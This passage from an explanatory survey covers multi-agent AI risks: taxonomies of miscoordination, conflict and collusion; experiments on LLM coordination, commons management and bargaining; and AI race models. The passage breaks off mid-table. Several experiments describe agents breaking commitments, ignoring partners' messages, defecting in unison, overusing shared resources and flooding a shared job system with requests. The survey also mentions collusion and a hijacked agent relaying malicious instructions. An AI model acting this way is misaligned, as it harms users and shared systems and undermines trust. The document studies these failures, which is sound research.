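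A commitment is credible when the party making it can't break it or would be worse off for breaking it. Credible commitments can make cooperation possible, since two platforms that could bind themselves to restrict would both gain. But they also help extortionists. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the hacker can credibly promise to unlock them.

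The other five factors come mostly from outside game theory. Researchers who study power grids and epidemics developed the ideas behind network effects. Selection pressures come from evolutionary biology, although evolutionary game theory also studies some of them. Work on destabilising dynamics examines how systems change over time, including systems that never settle into an equilibrium. Emergent agency draws on the study of complex systems such as ant colonies. In security, the victim's goals may hardly matter, since an attacker can exploit an agent whatever it was trying to do.

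The factors overlap. One side's private information may start a dispute, a feedback loop may then escalate it, and a lack of trust may keep the parties from settling. Hammond and colleagues don't claim the list is complete.

The survey's 13 case studies also show the limits of the three-part classification. The survey links one to miscoordination, five to conflict and two to collusion. The other five, including the flash crash and the rewritten articles, illustrate only risk factors, and some of them are not strategic failures. The articles may not even count as a multi-agent risk by the survey's own test, since one model, GPT-3.5, did all the rewriting.

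The evidence for the list is uneven. Only three of the 13 cases are historical events (the flash crash, Dead Hand and price-setting at German petrol stations), and none of those involved language models. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the survey in February 2025, acknowledged that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged.

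### Sorting by what the agents get wrong

In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both were offering the same biology textbook for about $24 million. Hammond and colleagues mention the episode when discussing collusion and again as an example of a simple feedback loop. By their definitions it looks more like conflict, since neither seller was likely to find a buyer at that price and both would have done better with a normal price.

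Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies it differently, by what went wrong with each agent's picture of the world. The starting point is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone pushes hard on the measure. A school that is judged by test scores may teach the test. Manheim describes five ways in which other agents can cause or exploit such a gap:

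- **Accidental steering:** several agents together push a system out of the range in which their methods work. Manheim puts the textbook here.
- **Coordination failure:** agents with compatible goals clash, for instance by spending money to outbid each other for a resource they could have shared.
- **Adversarial optimisation:** one agent finds the situations that another handles badly and steers it into them.
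- **Input spoofing and filtering:** one agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence. Some traders do this with orders they intend to cancel.
- **Goal co-option:** an attacker takes over the computer that the victim runs on, or changes the victim's goal directly.

In one of Manheim's models of accidental steering, each agent *i* tries to raise its own quantity *x*ᵢ. The agents' shared score rises with the total of these quantities up to a threshold *T*, but beyond *T* the total counts as a loss. Suppose four fishing fleets work separate waters and the threshold is 100 tonnes. If each catches 20 tonnes, the total is 80 and the shared score is +80. If each catches 30 tonnes, the total is 120 and the score is −120 because the fish population has collapsed. Each fleet's own figures improve with the larger catch, and none can see the danger by looking only at its own waters.

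Hammond and colleagues would call this miscoordination if the fleets share a goal, and conflict if each fishes for its own profit. Manheim's classification puts both cases in the same category, because the fleets are missing the same information about the total in both. It also distinguishes several kinds of attack that the three-part grid leaves out. But Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent's behaviour harms its own results because of what others do. Two sellers who successfully fix prices harm their customers but not themselves, so the definition excludes the most familiar kind of collusion.

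### Sorting by who delegates to whom

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count the people and the AI systems, always giving the people first:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or institution** | Single/single: a writer uses a chatbot | Single/multi: a company runs a team of agents |
| **Several people or institutions** | Multi/single: a family shares a household assistant | Multi/multi: rival sellers each use a pricing program |

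An institution counts as one person if its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat them as one. The textbook, the two platforms and the flash crash are all multi/multi cases, so the label is little help in working out what went wrong.

The scheme is more useful for seeing how a situation may change. Most technical safety research had focused on single/single delegation, but Critch and Krueger argue that a powerful system would not stay in that cell for long, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want a share of the control, and the system's creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also sell copies for profit, while competitors would try to build their own.

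People can disagree about whether a risk calls for technical work in advance. Only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, which is a reason for optimism. Pessimists can point to the flash crash, or to the First World War, which generals entered without having worked out how to fight with the weapons they had. Critch and Krueger don't try to predict which examples will be the better guide, but they argue that it is wise to prepare because their concern is human extinction, and a failure might leave no second chance.

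Their table also includes a problem missing from Hammond and colleagues' grid, in which there is only one AI agent but several players with partly opposed goals. An example is a family that disagrees about what its assistant should do.

### How official and expert bodies use the category

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* presented the three failures as a research proposal. A year later, the main international review of AI risks, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), included two of them. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and lists "miscoordination and conflict" among documented malfunctions, giving the example of agents that fail to manage a shared resource. It mentions collusion only among the gaps in the evidence, and describes evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems as limited.

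Bengio and colleagues treat these failures as problems of reliability, which they define as how far a system functions as its developer or user intended. That category fits the two platforms' case poorly, because their agents function exactly as intended. This would make it hard to decide who is liable. Bengio and colleagues do note that it may be difficult to identify when and how a failure occurred among several agents.

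Researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and agreed on ten principles for managing AI agents. One is multi-agent stability, meaning resilience against failures that arise from the interaction among agents rather than from any single agent or outside attacker. Under this principle, companies that deploy agents should test how the agents behave together, even if each has passed its own safety tests. The participants considered this principle one of the least developed of the ten. It focuses more on feedback loops and spreading errors than on clashing goals, so it draws more on engineering than on game theory.

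Researchers still draw the boundaries of the category differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 sets of safety tests using ten categories. One of these, multi-agent risks, includes collusion, cascading failures and coordination failures. But when one hijacked agent passes malicious instructions to another, the paper counts this as prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. Hammond and colleagues would put the same attack under multi-agent security.

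Governments have written little about multi-agent risks by name. When researchers at MIT used a language model to sort a collection of AI governance documents by risk, multi-agent risks were among the five least-covered subjects.

Experts nonetheless take the risk seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts gave each risk a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These figures are the experts' beliefs, not observed frequencies.

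The experts rated "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe risks, but not multi-agent risks. Competitive dynamics covers companies or states that release unsafe AI systems because they are racing one another. This can also be a social dilemma, with the companies and states as the players.

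## Why do agents with the same goal fail to coordinate?

Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate even though none of them gains from the failure. The two hospital robots in the doorway can get stuck because, as in the Coordination game, there are two equally good equilibria, one for each robot going first. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. If each robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go, they get stuck half the time.

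Two identical robots in the same position are likely to reach the same conclusion, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily help them coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Giving way works well with human drivers, who usually take the opening, but if both cars give way, neither moves. To break the tie, they need a difference between them and a rule for using it, such as letting the car with the lower serial number go first.

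### Conventions and focal points

People often solve such problems without discussing them. Around 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time and couldn't get in touch. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked just as well, but the station stood out, and each person could expect the other to think of it too. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

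The philosopher David Lewis took up Schelling's games in his 1969 book *Convention*, as *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* recounts. For Lewis, a convention is a regular pattern of behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem in a group. Each member follows it because the others do, and would follow a different pattern if the others did. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work just as well. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), this is arguably still the standard account in philosophy.

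Focal points depend on what influences the players' choices, and names influence language models. In one small card game, Hayler and colleagues had models from several companies write programs to play together. Most of the programs independently matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2 in order, so they coordinated almost perfectly. Older learning methods, which don't use names, arrive at a safe option that scores lower.

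Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate when they use different rules to choose between options. In one game, two programs had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the others, and a different one had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either rule works only if both programs use it. Even alphabetical order can lead to different choices, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

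Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when two driving agents follow different conventions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to move right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to move left, following Indian ones. In each simulation, an ambulance came up behind the two cars on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in words, and each driving model chose an action. A run failed if the cars' moves blocked the ambulance. The pair with different training failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for a pair of GPT-3.5 models without this training.

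The researchers made a clash likely by teaching the models opposite rules, and a real car would detect which country it was in. They also point out that the experiment had no complex sensors or continuous steering. The 5% is more interesting because the ordinary models already acted compatibly enough to let the ambulance through, and training each one to follow its local rules removed that compatibility. A developer who tested either trained model only with copies of itself would probably have missed the problem.

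### When the best solution is risky

The two solutions in the doorway were equally good, but in the Stag Hunt everyone prefers the joint hunt. Even so, joining is worthwhile only if the partner is likely enough to join too. If a joint catch is worth 4 to each hunter instead of the earlier 5, while a hare is still worth 3 and hunting the stag alone 0, the required probability that the partner joins rises from 60% to 75%.

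Game theorists call the joint hunt payoff-dominant because both players prefer it to the other equilibrium. They call catching hares risk-dominant, which here means it is the better choice for a hunter who thinks their partner is equally likely to join the hunt or catch hares. Catching hares has a payoff of 3, while attempting the joint hunt has an average payoff of 2.

The joint hunt becomes riskier as the group grows. Suppose a project succeeds only if all ten agents take part, and each takes part with probability 95%, independently of the others. An agent deciding whether to join needs the other nine to take part, which has a probability of 0.95⁹, or about 63%. Joining therefore has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.63, or about 2.5, which is less than the safe option offers, even though any two of these agents would do better by cooperating on a project that needed only the two of them. Each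 agent would have to be about 97% reliable for the ten-agent project to be worth joining, and about 99.7% reliable if the project needed a hundred agents. An agent that does this calculation stays out, and the others have reason to expect that, which gives them more reason to stay out too.

The calculation changes if the agents fail together. If a shared fault kept all ten away on the same 5% of occasions, each agent could count on the other nine 95% of the time.

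*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) describes the stag hunt game as a prototype of the social contract. The game comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which a hunter leaves his post to chase a passing hare. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where one man's rowing achieves nothing unless the other rows too. Hume's rowers keep pulling without having exchanged promises, and seeing each other's oars makes it easier for each to trust the other to continue.

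### Coordinating with strangers

Agents that train together can develop conventions that may be useless with anyone else. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with an unfamiliar partner without practice or prior agreement.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that practise with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But two agents that practised separately match only one time in nine, and score 0.11 on average. They would do better to pull the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one they can both single out.

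The training method other-play leads agents to that choice by shuffling the levers' labels differently for each agent, so that one agent's third lever may be another's seventh. A habit such as "always pull the third lever" then no longer works, but "pull the lever with the 0.9 reward" still does.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum of 25 points. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on a limited number of hints. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 with agents trained separately in the same way. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict which cards were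 playable raised it to 22.07.

The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent had not learned from human games, so avoiding private codes seems to make an agent easier for people to work with too, though the trial was small.

Other-play requires knowing in advance which labels can be swapped without changing the game. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these labels is computationally hard in general. They instead trained a chain of agents, each learning to respond to the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but it worked when Cui and colleagues trained the whole chain at once, including when the agents were paired with a program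 built to play like a person. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a way for agents to learn the swaps themselves. These agents scored above 23 in Hanabi even when their partner's play was relabelled.

Language models can attempt a new game just from reading the rules. Hayler and colleagues tested them on one called Cat & Dog. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which it is from behind a wall. They share every gain and loss, so their goals are identical. A correct guess is worth 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can switch a lamp on Bob's side on or off for free, or remove the wall for 5 points. (Either can also end the game for a point or less.)

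Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Using the lamp earns the full 10 if both players attach the same meaning to it, but loses 10 if they don't. If Bob reads it as Alice intends with probability *p*, it earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 75%, the same threshold as in the Stag Hunt. Strangers with no convention have only a 50% chance of attaching the same meaning to the lamp.

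The models often used the lamp anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, and then took "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, wrote that it was natural for "on" to mean dog. Some models switched the lamp on whichever animal they saw, so it carried no information. The models did worse when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of trials to only about 5%, almost always switching on the lamp instead.

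More reasoning doesn't reliably solve this. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall when set to reason briefly, but removed it 74% of the time when set to reason at length. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer and generally more capable than GPT-5.2, removed it only 11% of the time even at its highest reasoning setting.

Hayler and colleagues got much better results by telling both players to avoid any signal that they could replace with an equivalent one. All 16 pairings of four models, including each model with itself, then earned the safe 5 points in every game. But the instruction can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version without it, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points with a copy of itself because the two worked out a code as they played. With the instruction, it took the safe option every round and scored 50. Developers would also have to agree on an instruction first, which is itself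 a coordination problem, although they can talk to one another beforehand.

### Dividing up work and information

Agents on a large project have to settle many such questions at once. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game playable in a web browser. All the agents in a group ran on the same Claude model. Each group had 12 hours, a shared forum and a shared code repository.

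The researchers tracked the fraction of the agents' proposed changes that entered the common version. They also measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote more. An agent that worked only on its own files would score 0.

With 80 agents, the groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work. The results were similar whether the researchers assigned roles, appointed one agent as chief executive or just told the agents to form teams.

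None of the groups made a good game. Their interfaces were confusing, and the games didn't run at a speed people could follow. A high merge rate therefore shows only that the agents' changes didn't conflict. Dividing up the files is a sensible way to prevent conflicts, but someone still has to make the parts work together as a good game.

A group can also agree easily and be wrong. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ann's favour. Ben has four equally strong points in his favour, but each agent knows a different one. Every agent therefore sees three points for Ann and one for Ben, although together they know of four for him. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

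Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind about hiring, investment and property, with 400 trials for each model. The agents discussed each problem, then voted. The best option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, and 17 to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The weaker groups would have done better by deciding with a single coin toss, because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option.

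Human groups make the same mistake, since people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Giving more weight to a lone dissenter would help, but it would also make a group easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, one of the four sources an agent relied on sometimes lied, and the agent did better by being suspicious.

### Would better communication solve the problem?

If agents have the same goal and a reliable channel, one of them only needs to announce a plan. If the channel is unreliable, they face the two generals' problem. Two armies can win only by attacking together, but the enemy may capture their messengers. A general who proposes an attack at dawn can't be sure that the message arrived. The other can send a confirmation, but that may get lost too, and no number of further messages will make both of them certain. Syverson (2002) proposes a realistic solution in a book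 on convention and logic. But players often don't need certainty. With the Stag Hunt payoffs above, a message that gets through 90% of the time is enough for the sender to hunt stag, because the threshold is 75%.

The channel worked in recent experiments with programming agents, and they still failed. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents separate requests to change the same program. In the harder tasks, carrying out each request separately produced code that clashed, although a single solution could satisfy both. These were the success rates with Claude Opus 4.8:

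| Arrangement | Both requests satisfied |
|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
| Two agents, neither aware of the other | 16% |
| Two agents, aware of each other but unable to communicate | 26% |
| Two agents exchanging messages through a shared file | 20–22% |
| Two agents exchanging messages, each also given the other's request | 56% |
| Two agents taking turns | 54% |

Another messaging system reached 32% at best. The agents usually discussed the right part of the code, and in 59% of conversations about the harder tasks they reached a concrete agreement. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Some agents agreed on a correct design and still produced code that wouldn't combine, for instance because each left the merging to the other.

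Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, had found much the same with older models. Messages reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. One pair agreed which lines each would change but never discussed what values the code should use. The researchers examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had explained its plan and its partner acted as if it hadn't, and in 32%, an agent didn't keep a commitment. Only 26% came from a failure to exchange the necessary information. To address the first two problems, the protocol in *AECP* (2026) records agents' commitments and checks their code against them.

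So giving agents a better channel would not be enough, but getting them to use it better might be. Agents have to recognise that they need to coordinate, read messages before acting on old assumptions, and do what they agreed. The progress from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 suggests that some of these skills can improve from one model to the next, but the Cat & Dog results show that they don't always.

Deciding who is in charge of what also seems to help. When Mediratta and colleagues told each agent what the other had to do, most pairs put one agent in charge of the disputed code. Those pairs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, though they may also have had easier tasks. Taking turns worked nearly as well as using a single agent, and cost about the same as having two agents work in parallel, unaware of each other. But in a group of a hundred, an agent might have to wait for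 99 others before it could start.

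## Why do agents with different goals end up in conflict?

Agents with the same goal only have to find a plan. When their goals differ, they may all know of an outcome they would all prefer and still fail to reach it, as the two platforms do when both loosen their rules. This can happen because each gains by deviating from that outcome, because they can't agree on how to divide the benefits, or because each fears losing a race to a rival.

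### Cooperation when the game repeats

The two platforms loosen their rules partly because neither can respond to what the other does. They can respond if they face the same choice every month. Suppose both follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each platform restricts until the other loosens, then loosens in every month after that. A platform that loosens first gains 2 points in that month (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later month (1 instead of 3).

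Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the later months count. The discount factor, written *δ*, is the value of a payoff next month compared with the same payoff now. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next month at all. Restricting forever is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). Loosening now is worth 5 this month and 1 in every month after it, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). So restricting is at least as good when

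3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the payoff for defecting alone (here 5), *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation (3) and *P* the payoff for mutual defection (1). With a discount factor of 0.8, restricting forever is worth 15 and loosening only 9. With 0.4, restricting is worth 5 and loosening about 5.7, so the agreement collapses.

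The argument holds only if the platforms don't know which month will be the last. If both know, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both loosen in that month. Good behaviour in the month before then goes unrewarded too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. People don't always reason this way, as the early experiment at RAND showed.

The general result is the folk theorem. If a pair of average payoffs is possible in the game, and each player gets more than the other could limit it to, then some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those averages, provided the players are patient enough. A platform can always secure 1 by loosening, so an average of 3 each qualifies. So do averages of 2 and about 3.7, which result when one platform always restricts and the other loosens every third month. Both platforms loosening forever is also an equilibrium,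 however patient they are. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't predict it. Repetition gives the platforms many equilibria, and they will disagree about which is best.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four social dilemmas, telling each model to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 when they played once and 0.59 when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another with the same partner. Changing that chance to 70% or 90% made little difference. This fits the theory, since self-interested players can sustain cooperation in this test's prisoner's dilemma when the chance of another round is at least 50%, but it doesn't show that the models worked out that threshold.

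The models did much worse when they met a new partner every round, even though they could see how that partner had behaved before. They averaged between 0.23 and 0.32, depending on how much of the history they saw. Tewolde and colleagues prove that patient players can sustain cooperation in this setting too, if they know enough about each other's past, so the models failed to reach a cooperative equilibrium that was available. This matters for markets in which agents seldom deal with the same partner twice.

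Identical agents can also break an agreement all at once. Anthropic found that copies of Claude playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

### Fishing from the same lake

The same problem arises when larger groups share a resource, such as fishing crews on one lake. Economists call such a resource a commons. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a set of simulations called GovSim to test whether language models could manage one. In one simulation, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but the stock dies out if fewer than 5 tonnes are left.

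Suppose five agents fish a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double by the next month. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month 20 remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tonnes needed for another month's catch. Yet each agent has a reason to take a little more, because it keeps all of any extra tonne it catches. That tonne leaves the lake with 2 tonnes less fish the next month, but if the five share the loss equally, the agent bears only 0.4 tonnes of it.

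Two other simulations use the same mathematics in different settings. In one, shepherds share a pasture and each sheep eats a hectare of grass. In the other, factory owners share a river and each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of the water. The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most of the models failed every time, usually in the first month.

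Those early collapses were self-defeating as well as selfish. Five agents that empty the lake at once get 20 tonnes each, when restraint would have given each of them 120 over the year. Piatti and colleagues say most failures happened because the models couldn't work out the long-term effects of their choices. Asking the agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer, and letting them talk reduced overuse by 21%. Good behaviour was also fragile. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after they'd had three months to settle on a norm, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

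These models are now more than two years old, and results with newer ones depend heavily on the details of the game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw on a pool of $120 that also doubles each round up to its limit. GPT-5 and o3 kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in 40% of runs. But GPT-4o also succeeded in every run, so part of the improvement comes from an easier game. Taking is only slightly tempting in this game, because each dollar taken is worth a third of a point to the taker, while each dollar left is worth a quarter of a point to every agent, including the one that left it.

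Borah then let one agent move last and take as much of the remaining pool as it liked. With GPT-5 in all four roles, the pool collapsed in every run, lasting 3.8 rounds on average. The four agents' total payoff fell from 925 points to 185. Even if the powerful agent got all 185 points, it did worse than it would have with an equal share of the earlier 925, about 231 points.

Scarcity also makes a difference. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, reran the fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and made each agent need 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. When the lake could easily feed all five agents, the group got through 12 rounds without starvation in 52.5% of runs. That fell to 5% when the lake gradually shrank until the agents could manage only by saving early on. When it shrank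 further, so that even a well-managed lake couldn't feed five, no group avoided starvation. Letting the agents pass their own laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful but not when they were scarce. The last case is only partly a social dilemma, since some agents may have to go short whatever the group does.

Overusing a shared resource can be a mistake even for a selfish agent. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) acted as households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. They shared an energy reserve that refilled fastest when it was at a medium level. Each agent was told to keep its own supply going, and the agents couldn't communicate. All three models kept the reserve healthy when the households needed no more than it could replace. When the households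 needed 20% more, the agents overdrew the reserve, and by rounds 5 to 7 it had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, which reduced their own later supply.

The households could have lowered their demand instead. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish players with a discount factor of 0.95 would have preserved the reserve. The models failed to preserve it because they behaved like players who care much less about the future, although their instruction to keep the supply going gave them no reason to be so short-sighted.

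A computer system with limited capacity can be a commons, just as a lake can. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through such a system. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

### How two sides miss a deal that both prefer

In a dilemma, the agents know what cooperation would look like. But often agents must first agree on who gets what, and the talks can fail. The standard account of why comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) points out that both sides lose something by fighting, so there should always be some division of the stake that both prefer to a fight. To explain a war, we therefore have to identify what stopped the two sides from agreeing on such a division, not just what each could gain by fighting.

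The same reasoning applies to lawsuits. Suppose two companies claim the same $100,000 and leave the negotiation to their agents. One agent makes a single offer, and the other accepts it or goes to court, where the winner takes everything and each side pays $10,000 in costs. The responding company wins with a probability of 50% if its case is weak and 80% if it is strong. Its agent has read the files and knows which it is. The proposing agent doesn't. In thousands of dollars:

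| | Weak case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|
| What the responder expects from court | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 |
| What the proposer expects from court | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 | 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 |
| Offers that leave neither side worse off than court | 40 to 60 | 70 to 90 |

A deal exists in both columns. If the proposer offers 70, the responder accepts whether its case is weak or strong, and the proposer keeps 30. If the proposer offers 40, a responder with a weak case accepts (or certainly would for a penny more), and the proposer keeps 60. A responder with a strong case refuses, and the proposer gets 10 from court. If the case is weak with probability *q*, the low offer is worth 60*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 + 50*q*, on average. This is more than the 30 the proposer keeps by offering 70 whenever *q* is above 40%.

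Suppose half of all cases are weak. The proposer offers 40 and expects to get 35 on average, which is better than the 30 it could get for certain. Half of the disputes then go to court, and each of those wastes 20. Neither agent has made a mistake, since the proposer took a sensible gamble and the responder refused an offer worth less than it expected to get in court.

The proposer can't reliably learn the strength of the responder's case by asking, because a responder with a weak case would also call it strong, just as the owner of a bad car would call it good. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, a free announcement doesn't change the risk of war, as long as the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random. To be believable, a signal must carry a risk or burden that a weaker party would not want to accept. A country may mobilise its army to prevent a misunderstanding about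 its willingness to fight, but this can work as a signal because it creates a real danger of war, which a country that doesn't want to fight will be less willing to risk.

In July 1914, Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to give it even if it was bluffing. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Secrecy can also lead to conflict. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but if it had announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

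In the lawsuit, a responder with a strong case might be able to prove it by showing the files. That works if the files are convincing on their own and the other side can't use them to prepare a better defence. Repeated dealings can help too, since an agent with a reputation for bluffing will get worse offers later. The effect of better prediction is less certain. A proposer that could predict the strength of the responder's case perfectly would always settle, but one that merely became more confident that the case was weak might switch from the safe offer to the risky one.

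Sometimes the two sides disagree about their odds of winning. If both agents were certain of winning in court, each would demand at least 90 of the 100, and no division could satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would not disagree like this, so the disagreement must come from something only one side knows or from poor reasoning.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

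Two sides can fail to make peace even when they have the same information. For example, two states might dispute a territory that brings in 100 a year for the next three years. If they fought a war now, the winner would get all of that income. Each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost each side 10, so war is worth 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 to each. Splitting the income equally every year is worth 150 to each, so both prefer it to war.

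But one of the states is growing stronger, and after the first year the other's chance of winning will fall to 5%. A war over the remaining 200 would then be worth 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0 to the declining state, so the rising state could keep everything from then on without provoking a war. The declining state knows this, and the most the rising state can believably offer is all of this year's income, which is 100. The declining state expects 140 from fighting now, so it attacks.

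Fearon stresses that the shift in power doesn't cause this war by itself. If a court could hold the rising state to an equal split, both sides would sign. Companies can often solve this problem with contracts, but nobody can enforce a treaty on a great power in the same way. AI agents, however, may find ways to bind themselves that people don't have.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to a state that is close to building superintelligent AI. It argues that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk that a rival will strike first. As the numbers above show, the faster and larger the expected shift in power, the less the rising state can offer today to make up for what its rival will lose later. The argument holds only if the rival sees the shift coming and believes that an attack could stop it.

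Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne. He finds this a less convincing explanation for war, because the sides can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for instance, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Such solutions may still be impractical in some cases, and probably nobody in 1870 proposed that two princes take turns as king of Spain.

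### Races to build AI

Players in a technology race can come into conflict just because each fears that the other will arrive first, even if they have no dispute over how to divide anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI system. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works rather than causing a disaster.

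A team gets 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. With two such teams and *µ* = 2, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| What each team knows about capability | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own level | 0 |
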